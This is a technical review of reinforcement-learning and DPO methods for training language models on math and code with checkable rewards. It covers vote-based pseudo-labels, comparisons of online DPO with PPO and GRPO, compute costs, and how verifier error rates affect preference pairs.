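For training on mathematics, Jiao and colleagues compared labels based on GPT-4o's answers, taken from one solution to each of 500,000 problems, with labels based on a vote among the policy's own solutions. They first fine-tuned Mathstral-7B on GPT-4o's solutions, which brought it to 61.4% on MATH. A round of DPO with GPT-4o's answers as the key raised this to 66.7%, and two rounds with the model's own votes took it to 68.6%.

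Much of the first gain came from how the group formed the pairs. With pairs of whole solutions, GPT-4o's keys raised the score only to 63.0%. The group reached 66.7% by using pairs of partial solutions and scoring each partial solution from three completions.

The order of the two sources mattered. Training on GPT-4o's keys and then for one round on votes gave 67.8%. The reverse order gave 65.2%, below the 66.7% from GPT-4o's keys alone, so the early round on votes seems to have done lasting harm. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the better labels should come first. Each sequence had one run, and the two sources labelled different sets of problems.

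The code experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model and used training problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises. APPS includes real tests, so the experiments could use them for comparison.

| Source of the tests | Generated tests that are correct (%) | Pass@1 on APPS (%) | Pass@1 on LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | – | 15.4 | 22.9 |
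| Tests supplied with APPS | – | 16.9 | 22.9 |
| Vote among the policy's programs | 62.7 | 17.4 | 23.4 |
| Vote among GPT-4o's programs | 82.4 | 17.9 | 24.0 |
| Policy's vote, with fewer tests | not reported | 14.8 | 21.1 |

Surprisingly, the generated tests, more than a third of which are wrong, did better than the real ones. Jiao and colleagues attribute this to the number of tests. APPS supplies about five per training problem, which lets some wrong programs through, while the generated suites have about ten. When the group cut the generated suites to at most the size of the real ones, the model fell below its starting score.

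The pairing rule probably helped too. If each of ten tests were independently correct 63% of the time, a correct program would pass all ten only about 1% of the time. Requiring a perfect score would discard nearly every correct program, so Jiao and colleagues required the chosen program only to pass at least half of the tests and do clearly better than the rejected one. A correct program would pass about six of the ten on average, while a program with unrelated errors would pass fewer. With the real tests, a chosen whole program had to pass everything. The two setups therefore differ in their pairing rules as well as their tests, and a graded rule with the real tests might have closed the gap.

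### Tests that a stronger model writes

In *PLUM*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a reference solution along with the tests, and kept the tests only if the reference solution passed them. About 64% passed this filter on the clearest set of instructions and 42% on the most complex. The filter removes careless tests, but it cannot detect a misreading of the task that affects both the solution and the tests.

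The policy then wrote at least 20 programs per task. The group removed programs that did not run, and paired those that passed every test with those that failed at least one. DPO raised the average score over four short-problem benchmarks for five of six models. CodeQwen1.5 went from 76.8% to 79.6%, while fine-tuning on its passing programs reached 78.6%. DeepSeek-Coder went from 71.8% to 74.9%, based on its four scores (the paper prints an average of 77.4%, which does not match them). KTO, which could use all the responses, did better than DPO for five of the six models.

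PLUM also includes a small test of iterative training. Sampling new programs from the policy between updates raised DPO's LeetCode score from 36.7% to 37.2% for CodeQwen1.5 and from 22.2% to 23.3% for Magicoder-DS. These gains are one and two more problems solved, respectively, out of 180.

### Ranking programs and tests together

When the model being trained also writes the tests, a failed test may mean that the program is wrong or that the test is. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSTC*, had StarCoder2-15B-Instruct write several programs and several tests for each task, ran every program on every test, and then chose in four steps:

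1. The chosen program is the one that passes the most tests.
2. The chosen test is the hardest one it passes, meaning the one that the fewest programs pass.
3. The rejected test is the easiest one that at least one program fails.
4. The rejected program is the one that passes the fewest tests, among those that fail the rejected test.

A program that passes a hard test is more likely to be good, and one that fails an easy test is more likely to be bad. Liu and colleagues joined each program to its test, so each response is the code followed by a statement that it should pass the test. This statement is true in the chosen response and false in the rejected one, even if the test is wrong. But a response is also consistent when a wrong program passes a wrong test, so the preference order can be reliable even if the chosen program is incorrect.

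Liu and colleagues estimated the quality of the pairs with tests generated by a much larger model. The chosen program was right and the rejected one wrong in 36.9% of pairs, compared with 26.2% for their baseline. Their other figures imply that only 1.7% of pairs ranked a wrong program above a right one, down from 4.2%, and that the main defect was pairs in which both programs were wrong, which made up about 46% of the total.

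DPO on these pairs raised StarCoder2's score on HumanEval from 72.0% to 74.4%, while DPO on the baseline pairs lowered it to 70.1%. On MBPP, the baseline pairs did slightly better, with 76.9% against 76.4%. The group reports that both parts of the method are necessary, but leaving out the joined tests improved three of the eight scores.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CodeDPO*, ranked programs and tests by a method modelled on PageRank, Google's early algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them. Every program and every test starts with a score of 1. In each round, a program's new score is

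$$s'(\text{program}) = (1-d)\,s(\text{program}) + d \sum_{\text{tests it passes}} s(\text{test})$$

and a test's score changes in the same way, with a sum over the programs that pass it. Suppose programs A and B both pass tests 1 and 2, while program C passes tests 2 and 3. With $d = 0.5$, all three programs score 1.5 after one round, because each passes two tests. But the tests now score 1.5, 2 and 1, so after another round A and B have 2.5 and C has 2.25. C falls behind because no other program passes test 3.

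On HumanEval, where real tests are available, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the programs' true correctness. Counting passed tests gave 0.77, and requiring a program to pass all of them gave 0.61. A 1.3-billion-parameter model that started at 31.5% on HumanEval reached 42.1% after training on pairs ranked by the scores, 37.2% with pairs ranked by the counts and 34.8% with pairs from the all-tests rule. Training on random pairs lowered it to 21.3%.

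The much larger DeepSeek-Coder-V2 wrote all the programs and tests, so these gains are not self-improvement. Fine-tuning the small model on the best programs was enough to reach 39.0%, so imitation could explain most of the improvement. Like any vote, the scores can also reward shared errors. If several programs and a test are based on the same misunderstanding, the programs raise each other's scores.

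### How long a model's own votes keep helping

Training on votes can reinforce a shared mistake. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a problem 45% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time. If each round reaches the optimum of the KL objective at $\beta = 1$ and the resulting model becomes the next reference, the wrong answer rises to 69%, 86% and 94% over three rounds, while the right one falls to 20%, 9% and 4%. If a model answered 0 to every question, every vote would be unanimous, and neither DPO nor GRPO would get any signal to correct it.

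This calculation treats each problem separately, but a model can also learn from the problems that it labels correctly. Jiao and colleagues collected 1,580 MATH test questions on which the fine-tuned Mathstral's vote was wrong. After the training round on GPT-4o's keys, the model answered 23.6% of them correctly. Two rounds on its own votes raised this to 26.7%, about 49 more questions, so at this stage training on the votes did more than reinforce old errors.

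Both groups' later rounds show signs of a limit. Prasad and colleagues found that a third round on votes added 0.3 points on GSM8K and almost nothing on MATH. Over the three rounds, the model became more consistent, with a growing share of votes going to the most common answer, but the GSM8K accuracy of that answer slipped from 71.5% to 70.8%. Llama-3.1's voting accuracy, by contrast, still rose in the second round. With fine-tuning on winning solutions, voting accuracy fell in the second round for both models on both benchmarks.

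Adding new problems each round seems to delay the plateau. Mathstral used the same 300,000 problems in every round of voting, and its MATH score went from 67.8% to 68.6% and then down to 68.2%. Llama-3.1 8B received about 160,000 new problems each round and improved in all five rounds, from 55.0% to 57.8%. The models and problem sets differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. In the code experiments, the share of the policy's own tests that were correct rose from 62.7% to 66.8% after one round and then stopped rising. Jiao and colleagues blame the plateau partly on the labels and partly on a shortage of moderately difficult problems, which also limits training with a real answer key.

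These experiments, all from 2024, used DPO or KTO, not GRPO. They recounted the votes once per round, at most five times on the policy's own labels. Fully online training would recount them at every update, giving a shared mistake many more chances to grow. Five safe rounds are therefore weak evidence that a long online run would be safe.

### When a pseudo-label came close to a true one

Only Prasad's and Jiao's groups ran a control with real answers or tests, both on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Prasad's experiments, training on vote labels came close to training on real answers when the model's sampled answers already agreed on many problems and the group discarded uncertain votes. These conditions were easy to meet on GSM8K, where voting produced 5,300 pairs from the original problems in the first round. On MATH, voting produced 600 pairs, compared with 2,700 from the answer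 key, and the group needed another 1,200 generated problems to make up some of the difference.

For code, the generated tests matched or beat the real ones only when there were about twice as many of them, under a pairing rule that tolerated some wrong tests. The real test suites were also short, which made them imperfect verifiers. Neither group tested whether votes can replace an answer key on problems where the model's most common answer is usually wrong.

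## Iterative and online DPO against PPO and GRPO under the same reward

DPO, PPO and GRPO can all learn from the same answer keys and tests, so an experiment can compare how well each one uses a verifier's verdicts. A fair comparison gives every method the same starting model, prompts, verifier, number of sampled responses and tuning effort. A difference in any of these can easily hide a difference between the loss functions.

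Compute is harder to hold equal because DPO usually trains on fewer of the sampled responses than GRPO does. None of the comparisons below gives the methods equal GPU time.

### PPO's lead on programming contests in 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that PPO beat DPO on every task they tried, from dialogue to programming. Their programming experiments used Code Llama, a family of coding models that newer ones have since surpassed, and APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other. For DPO, they sampled five programs per problem from the starting model and labelled them using the same tests.

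| Problems solved within five attempts (%) | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7B**, fine-tuned starting model | 30.0 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 20.9 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| PPO | 29.4 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| **13B**, fine-tuned starting model | 33.7 | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 33.0 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| PPO | 36.4 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| **34B**, fine-tuned starting model | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
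| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

DPO lowered all nine scores. PPO also lowered the smallest model's three scores but raised the other six, and its gains grew with model size.

The gap was wider on CodeContests, a harder set of contest problems. The 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, and submitted 10 of the rest. The starting model solved 15.2% of the test problems this way, and PPO raised this to 22.4%. With iterative DPO, the model solved 3.2%. With offline DPO, trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, it solved none and produced many meaningless code fragments.

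PPO and DPO used the same starting model, problems and tests, but the comparison was unequal in other ways. PPO went through the APPS problems 16 times and wrote new programs each time, whereas DPO made a single pass over its pairs because its performance deteriorated. Many of DPO's chosen programs also came from the dataset, because Xu and colleagues used a dataset solution when none of the five samples was correct. Given five attempts at each test problem, the 34-billion-parameter starting model solved 39% of introductory problems and only 4% of competition problems. If the training problems were similarly hard for it, most of the chosen programs came from the dataset.

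Pairs like these let DPO lower its loss by learning to recognise where the code came from. Another of the group's experiments shows how much this matters. With a 13-billion-parameter model, DPO solved 0.24% of APPS problems within five attempts when the model had not first been fine-tuned on the task, and 12.8% when it had. PPO's results depended little on the starting point, at 13.8% without fine-tuning and 15.1% with it.

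Tuning mattered just as much for PPO. With a batch size of 64 and no other adjustments, PPO cut the largest model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, so a comparison at that point would have favoured DPO, which scored 34.2%. Normalising the advantages brought PPO's score to 38.1%, a larger batch to 42.3%, and a reference model that slowly followed the policy to 44.4%. For DPO on APPS, trying several batch sizes and three values of $\beta$ made little difference.

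Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, using a reference model that produces responses A and B with probability one half each and never produces C. If the only pair in the dataset prefers A to B, any policy that never produces B brings the DPO loss to zero, including one that answers C 90% of the time. PPO cannot learn that policy, because its penalty for drift rules out responses that the reference model never gives. The argument is sound for a fixed dataset, but with online sampling the policy would soon produce C and the verifier would check it. The 2024 results are therefore strong evidence against DPO on other people's programs, but little evidence about DPO on fresh samples.

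### Parity on one 8-billion-parameter model

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta ran the comparison with DPO on fresh samples that the earlier work lacked. All their runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and drew prompts from the same 261,440 NuminaMath problems. Every run also used Math-Verify as the verifier, 64 prompts per batch, the same learning rate and a limit of 2,048 tokens per response. The table gives accuracy with standard errors in brackets.

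| Accuracy (%) | MATH-500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

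Lanchantin and colleagues write that online DPO marginally outperformed GRPO, but the data hardly support even that. The standard errors come from 50 sets of answers per model, so they don't include random variation between training runs. The two semi-online runs give a rough idea of that variation. Refreshing every 10 updates scored 1.7 points lower on MATH-500 than refreshing every 100, though fresher samples have no obvious reason to hurt. Online DPO's lead over GRPO is only 0.6 points. The gap between offline DPO and all the other trained models is much larger and appears on all three tests.

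This is the best controlled of the four comparisons here, though some differences remain. GRPO used 8 responses per prompt, after the researchers had also tried 4 and 12, which gave 55.7% and 57.6% on MATH-500. They do not report how many responses DPO sampled to find its pairs. They also experimented more with DPO, testing the likelihood term, the reference model and several variants of the loss.

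The GRPO in these runs was also simplified. It subtracted the group's mean reward but, in the researchers' formula, did not divide by the standard deviation. It also left out division by response length, which they found less stable, and made one update per batch of samples. Removing the two divisions brings GRPO closer to the plain gradient of the success rate, and DPO's first update has the same direction as that gradient. Parity between the two methods is therefore less surprising here than it would be with the original GRPO.

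Averaging DPO's loss over all pairs made no substantial difference, so the noise from drawing a single pair was probably not what limited training. The group also saw no substantial difference in reward or entropy when it added GRPO's loss to this all-pairs version with a weight of 0.01 or 0.001. Both losses initially push the model in the same direction on a given prompt, so the small added term may have done little more than change the step size.

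### Length collapse and entropy collapse

Online DPO was harder to keep stable than GRPO. Its responses became drastically shorter unless the reference model was updated with the policy, whereas GRPO matched the best DPO runs with a fixed reference model.

The shortening probably began because the starting model's short answers were more often correct than its long ones. The chosen response in a random pair therefore tended to be the shorter one, so the policy could fit many of the labels just by writing less. Rajaee's group saw the opposite in Lean, where training on the pairs made the model write longer tactics.

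In runs where the reference model moved with the policy, responses gradually became longer instead of collapsing. It is unclear why moving the reference model helped, since a fixed one is supposed to restrain the policy. Part of the reason may be that a fixed reference model restrains the policy only weakly under verifier labels, because the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Xu and colleagues found that a moving reference model also improved results in PPO, and argued that a fixed one keeps the policy too close to its starting point. That would explain why a policy learns too little, but not why its responses collapse.

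Entropy fell under both GRPO and online DPO even when the average response length stayed stable, so shorter answers cannot explain the fall. Lanchantin and colleagues found no such fall under offline DPO, but they measured entropy on the sampled responses, which in that run all came from the starting model, so the trained model's entropy may have fallen undetected.

Training on wrong responses seems to slow this collapse in entropy. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with RAFT++, which trains only on correct responses. RAFT++ improved faster for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed as its entropy settled at a low level, and GRPO overtook it. Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, while leaving the lower one at 0.2, steadied the entropy of RAFT++ and improved its later training. The higher limit lets the probability of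 unlikely tokens rise further before clipping stops the increase. DPO also learns from wrong responses, but it has no clipping limit to adjust.

### Less favourable results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B

Much of the other evidence comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model already trained heavily on mathematics. In February 2025, soon after the release of DeepSeek-R1, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) published Online-DPO-R1, which used iterative DPO despite its name. In each round, the latest policy generated several responses to each problem, a rule-based reward rather than a learned reward model scored them, and the best and worst formed a pair.

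RLHFlow also trained a model using PPO without any prior fine-tuning. The project's model page, *Qwen2.5 7B DPO*, reports that it scored 79.4% on MATH-500, 62.5% on AMC 2023, 43.3% on AIME 2024, 40.7% on OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) and 33.1% on Minerva Math (university-level science and mathematics questions), for an average of 51.8%. The project's corresponding DPO model averaged 47.0%, almost 5 points lower.

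This average is noisy because AIME, which counts for a fifth of it, has only 30 problems. A score of 43.3% means 13 problems solved, with a standard error of about 9 points, which alone gives the average a standard error of about 1.8 points. Xiong and colleagues left AIME 2024 out of their study because its trends were noisy for every algorithm.

Results from DPO-VP, another 2025 project, are more favourable to DPO. A single round of DPO on Qwen2.5's own responses helped, whether a simple reward model or plain answer checking selected the pairs. Further rounds also used new responses to update the reward model, so that it and the policy could improve together. The paper contrasts this with reinforcement learning setups, which typically leave the reward model fixed. The final model averaged 48.2% on five mathematics benchmarks. Among the published models used for comparison, SimpleRL-Zero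 scored 48.8%, PURE-VR 47.7% and the DPO model from Online-DPO-R1 47.0%. Training needed only one 80 GB GPU.

Of the three rival models, only SimpleRL-Zero and PURE-VR used reinforcement learning, so these figures show one narrow loss and one narrow win. They are weaker evidence than runs within a single study because published models differ in their training problems, length limits and number of updates, and each team chooses when to stop training. The result also depends on which rivals are chosen, and these three do not include the PPO model from Online-DPO-R1, which averaged 51.8%.

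Reported scores differ even for the base model before training. RLHFlow reports that PPO added 27.0 points on MATH-500, which implies a starting score of 52.4%. Xiong and colleagues measured 41.3% for the same base model, averaging 16 fully random samples per problem. That 11-point difference is much larger than the gaps between DPO-VP and the methods it is compared with.

Xiong and colleagues avoided this problem by evaluating every method themselves, and they say they tuned each one to its best performance. RAFT fine-tunes the current policy on its correct responses, and RAFT++ adds the probability ratios and clipping that GRPO uses. Reinforce is a simple policy-gradient method that here raises the probability of correct responses with a reward of +1 and lowers that of wrong ones with a reward of −1. Reinforce-Rej is the same except that it skips prompts whose responses are all correct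 or all wrong.

| Accuracy (%) | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.3 | 11.0 | 18.6 | 23.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 76.0 | 31.2 | 39.3 | 48.8 |
| RAFT | 77.4 | 40.8 | 38.6 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 79.0 | 39.3 | 39.1 | 52.5 |
| Reinforce | 80.1 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 53.9 |
| RAFT++ | 80.2 | 44.9 | 43.3 | 56.1 |
| GRPO | 81.3 | 45.5 | 42.2 | 56.3 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 81.9 | 44.2 | 43.1 | 56.4 |

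DPO came last among the trained models, averaging 7.5 points below GRPO and also trailing RAFT, which trains only on correct responses. Minerva Math accounted for nearly two thirds of the gap between DPO and GRPO. On OlympiadBench, DPO was 2.9 points behind GRPO and level with PPO.

The DPO run used the Online-DPO-R1 software and the other runs used a different library, so implementation differences may account for part of the gap. The evidence against parity is one DPO run on one model, because there is no DPO result for the group's second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

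This result could differ from Meta's because the two groups refreshed their samples at different rates. Xiong and colleagues tested iterative DPO, whose responses go stale during each round, and it finished 5.3 points behind GRPO on MATH-500. In Meta's experiment, offline DPO finished 4.4 points behind GRPO, and more frequent refreshing removed the gap. If staleness explains both gaps, semi-online DPO on Qwen should catch up with GRPO. None of these groups ran that experiment, and the difference could equally come from the models or the software.

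Xiong and colleagues also examined why GRPO beats Reinforce. Removing prompts with only wrong responses improved Reinforce the most, while dividing by the standard deviation added little. They conclude that GRPO's main strength is that it ignores such prompts. This cannot explain why DPO performed worse, because DPO also ignores these prompts, which yield no preference pairs.

Their explanation is also incomplete, because subtracting the mean reward gives every response in an all-wrong group a weight of zero, which should remove those prompts as effectively as filtering does. Yet the version of Reinforce that subtracted the mean did not improve the reward and drifted further from the starting model. Something other than filtering must explain the difference between the two variants, perhaps how they weight the responses in mixed groups.

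### The cost of each method

A rough calculation shows where DPO saves work. It assumes a batch of 64 prompts with 8 responses each, where half of the prompts have both correct and incorrect responses, as in Meta's runs. One unit is the work of one forward pass through the model for one response. Computing gradients takes about two more units, so training on a response takes 3, and the reference model adds 1. PPO also trains a value model, which adds 3 if it is as large as the policy. The last row assumes that generation takes five times as long per unit as training, because a model generates tokens one at a time.

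| | DPO, one pair per prompt | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses generated | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| Responses trained on | 64 | 256 | 512 |
| Training work (units) | 256 | 1,024 | 3,584 |
| Training and generation time (units) | 2,816 | 3,584 | 6,144 |

DPO does a quarter of GRPO's training work, but the total time falls by only about 21% because both must generate the same 512 responses. The saving is even smaller when generation is slower, as with long reasoning traces. Averaging DPO over all pairs removes the saving, because the policy then has to process all 256 responses. The PPO column is somewhat unfair to PPO, which does not need groups and can draw one response for each of 512 different prompts.

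PPO needs more memory than online DPO or GRPO because it also trains a value model. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with Adam usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimiser state, or 112 gigabytes, and a value model of the same size doubles that. A frozen reference model adds about 14 gigabytes. DPO-VP used a single 80-gigabyte GPU, so it must have saved memory somehow, perhaps by moving part of the optimiser state off the GPU. The same methods would work for GRPO.

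Lanchantin and colleagues argue that DPO also saves memory by training on two responses instead of a whole group. This is true only when the GPU processes the whole group at once. GRPO's advantages are fixed numbers once the verifier has scored the group, so a trainer can instead process one response at a time and add up the gradients. DPO's main saving over GRPO is therefore time. Fully online DPO can also save a little memory if the reference model is refreshed at every update, because the reference probabilities are then the policy's own and no separate copy is needed.

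Online training can also leave hardware idle. If each update waits for new responses, the training GPUs sit idle until the longest response in the batch is finished. Meta's mathematics runs used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation. If, for example, generating a batch took 30 seconds and an update took 10, alternating the two would take 40 seconds per update. Generating the next batch during the update would reduce this to about 30 seconds, and adding generation GPUs would reduce it further.

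Asynchronous generation produces responses ahead of training, so the model trains on slightly outdated ones. DPO can use them without changing its loss, because a checker's verdict on an old response remains valid. Meta refreshed the generating model every 100 updates, so the average response was about 50 updates old, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

PPO and GRPO correct for outdated responses with probability ratios and clipping, which let PPO tolerate a small delay between generating responses and training on them. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the proof behind PPO's token-level correction does not apply to GRPO, which assigns a single advantage to the whole response. They ran GRPO only on fresh responses, so their results show that DPO tolerates a delay but do not show that GRPO tolerates it less well.

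Xiong and colleagues found some evidence that the correction helps. They split batches of 1,024 prompts into mini-batches of 512, so training made at least two updates on each set of responses. Adding ratios and clipping to RAFT raised its average from 52.3% to 56.1%. RAFT with ratios but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT, probably because a few extreme ratios dominated the updates.

### The case for each

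Evidence beyond Xu and colleagues' flawed comparison also supports on-policy reinforcement learning. PPO beat iterative DPO in Online-DPO-R1, and both PPO and GRPO beat it in the study by Xiong and colleagues. The two teams share members, so the second had every opportunity to get DPO working well. PPO and GRPO can use graded rewards directly, whereas DPO first needs a rule for pairing responses. PPO and GRPO also include ways to handle old samples and falling entropy. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, PPO helped the largest model most, which is encouraging for training larger models.

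The main evidence for DPO comes from the only comparison here that refreshed its samples often. DPO matched GRPO in that comparison while training on one pair per prompt, even when the samples were up to 100 updates old. Because DPO works with old samples, it is easy to keep the GPUs that generate samples and the GPUs that train the model busy at the same time. DPO also needs no value model, and DPO-VP shows that with a single GPU, a small team can get close to some published reinforcement learning results.

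For short mathematical solutions and a model of about 8 billion parameters, accuracy is not a good reason to prefer GRPO to DPO with frequent refreshes, so the choice depends mostly on hardware and on how hard it is to keep DPO stable. The evidence favours GRPO over DPO that refreshes only once per round.

### Larger models, longer traces and pass@k

These four comparisons, all from 2024 or 2025, do not show whether parity holds at a larger scale. The mathematics runs used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest coding model had 34 billion. Responses were also short, limited to 1,024 tokens in Xu's experiments on code, 2,048 in Meta's and 4,096 in those by Xiong and colleagues. Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens.

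DPO's margin sums log-probability changes over all tokens, so the same change per token produces a larger margin in longer responses. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in the chosen response by 0.001 and lowers it by the same amount for every token in the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$ and 300 tokens per response, the margin is 0.06, and the factor that scales the update falls only from 0.5 to 0.49. With 10,000 tokens per response, the margin is 2 and the factor falls to 0.12. Under a fixed reference model, DPO's updates from long pairs would thus shrink sharply after tiny changes to each token. A smaller $\beta$ or a frequently refreshed reference model should prevent this, but these experiments did not test either on long traces.

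It is also unclear whether DPO and GRPO differ in pass@k at large k, which measures how many problems a model can solve at all. In Xu's experiments, PPO raised the 34-billion-parameter model's pass@1,000 on CodeContests from 12.0% to 21.4%, so reinforcement learning can increase the number of problems a model solves as well as how often it solves them, but that ablation did not include DPO. In mathematics, entropy falls similarly under DPO and GRPO, which suggests a similar loss of variety, but entropy per token is a poor guide to how many different solutions a model can find. Lanchantin and colleagues may already have the data for a direct check, since they sampled 50 answers per problem from each trained model and reported only the average accuracy.

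## How often checkers are wrong, and what that does to training

The theory of online DPO assumes the checker's verdicts are correct, and the comparisons with PPO and GRPO used the same verdicts for every method. Real checkers make mistakes, at rates that vary widely with the checker, its settings and the problems. Each preference pair depends on two verdicts, so a low error rate per response can become a high error rate per pair.

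### Measured error rates

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, found that rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. It cites 2025 tests by Huang and colleagues in which at least 99% of the mathematics answers that such checkers accepted were correct. But the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers on average, and only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.

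A checker's settings can matter as much as its design. In a 2026 audit, E. Xin rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms and ran them through four configurations of widely used checkers. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most lenient accepted 95.2%. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on about half of the rewrites.

The TinyV paper, which introduces a small language model that rechecks rejected answers, reports that 38.5% of 226,000 responses rejected by a checker were correct. For DPO, this share is more useful than the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that are rejected, because DPO draws its rejected responses from those the checker rejects. A checker that rejects 13% of correct answers would give a similar share, 34%, on problems that the policy solves 80% of the time.

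Answer keys can also be wrong. Of the model answers marked wrong that Zhu and Kang (2026) collected, 16.4% were right, because the key was incomplete or the checker missed an equivalence. In a sample of text-to-SQL questions, the kind of task ExCoT trained on, 62% had annotation errors.

Test suites tend to err the other way, by accepting wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the original MBPP tests accept 15.3% of the programs that a larger suite rejects, although only about half of these programs proved wrong on inspection. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, a deliberate search found a wrong fix that passes the tests. A policy may rarely produce such a fix by itself. The tests in a training set may also be better or worse than those in a benchmark, but R2E-Gym, which was built for training, did about as badly in the same audit,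 with at least 25% of tasks affected.

With proof checkers, the problem is errors in the formal statements. An audit of five Lean benchmarks reported 4,833 faults, 398 of them backed by a mechanical proof. Some faults made a theorem trivially true or impossible to prove.

### What an error does to a preference pair

Let $p$ be the share of responses to a prompt that are correct, $f_+$ the false-positive rate and $f_-$ the false-negative rate. The verifier then accepts a share

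$$a = p(1-f_-) + (1-p)f_+$$

of all responses. With $p = 0.1$ and both error rates at 5%, it accepts 9.5% of responses rightly and 4.5% wrongly. About 32% of the chosen responses are therefore wrong, because the few correct responses have to compete with false positives from a much larger pool. Only 0.6% of the rejected responses are right.

| Responses that are correct | Pairs in the right order (%) | Both wrong (%) | Both right (%) | Reversed (%) |
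|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.1 | 83.9 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 10% | 67.5 | 32.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 90.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 67.5 | 0.4 | 32.0 | 0.2 |

If the checker's errors on different responses are independent, these shares don't depend on how many responses the policy samples. Most bad pairs contain two wrong or two right responses, and very few are reversed, with a wrong response preferred over a right one.

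False positives also create pairs where there should be none. With a 5% false-positive rate and 8 samples, a prompt that the policy never solves yields a pair 34% of the time, and both responses in that pair are wrong. If half of the prompts always gave a proper pair and the policy never solved the other half, about a quarter of all pairs would come from the unsolved prompts.

A pair of two wrong responses does less harm than it might seem to. If errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether a response is correct, the wrong responses that the verifier accepts look like the ones it rejects. DPO pushes one up and the other down, and over many such pairs the pushes cancel. Only the correctly ordered pairs, minus the reversed ones, give the first update a consistent direction. Their difference works out as

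$$s = J\,\frac{p(1-p)}{a(1-a)}, \qquad J = 1 - f_+ - f_-$$

and the average DPO update per pair is $s$ times what a perfect verifier would give. With both error rates at 5%, $s$ is 0.90 at $p = 0.5$, 0.67 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.16 at $p = 0.01$.

$J$ is also central to Gupta and Joshi's account of noise in reinforcement learning. If GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, random errors multiply its average update by $J$. If $J$ is 0, the verdicts carry no information about correctness, and if it is negative, training moves toward wrong answers. For DPO, the same factor appears with an extra term that depends on the prompt's difficulty.

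Random errors also give DPO's loss a minimum, which it lacks under a perfect verifier. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong responses and rejects 5% of right ones, it reverses a comparison between a right and a wrong response once for every 361 times it orders them correctly. The loss is then lowest at a margin of $\log 361$, or about 5.9, which is too large to restrain the policy much.

### Random errors in training

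The most detailed noise experiment uses GRPO on code. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on MBPP, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. For a set share of prompts, they inverted every test result for all 16 responses. In DPO, this would swap the chosen and rejected responses. The scores below are each run's best on 90 held-out problems, averaged over three to six runs. The model scored 48.7% before training.

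| Groups with inverted results | Tests passed (%) | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | – |
| 5% | 88.8 | −1.2 (−5.9 to +3.5) |
| 10% | 89.4 | −0.6 (−2.6 to +1.4) |
| 15% | 89.2 | −0.8 (−2.6 to +1.0) |
| 20% | 89.6 | −0.4 (−2.0 to +1.2) |
| 25% | 88.4 | −1.7 (−3.2 to −0.1) |
| 30% | 88.0 | −2.0 (−3.7 to −0.4) |
| 40% | 81.7 | −8.3 (−13.7 to −3.0) |
| 50% | 59.9 | −30.1 (−48.1 to −12.2) |

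Plesner and colleagues are more cautious in the paper than in its title, pointing out that the intervals allow larger losses and that their results do not establish a general tolerance threshold. Still, inverting 30% of groups lowered the score by only about two points, a strikingly small loss. Inverting a whole group reverses all its advantages, so the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to $1 - 2 \times 0.3$, or 0.4, of its original size. At 50%, the correctness signal should average to zero, yet the model still improved on its starting score, probably because the noise did not affect a penalty for answers without a code block.

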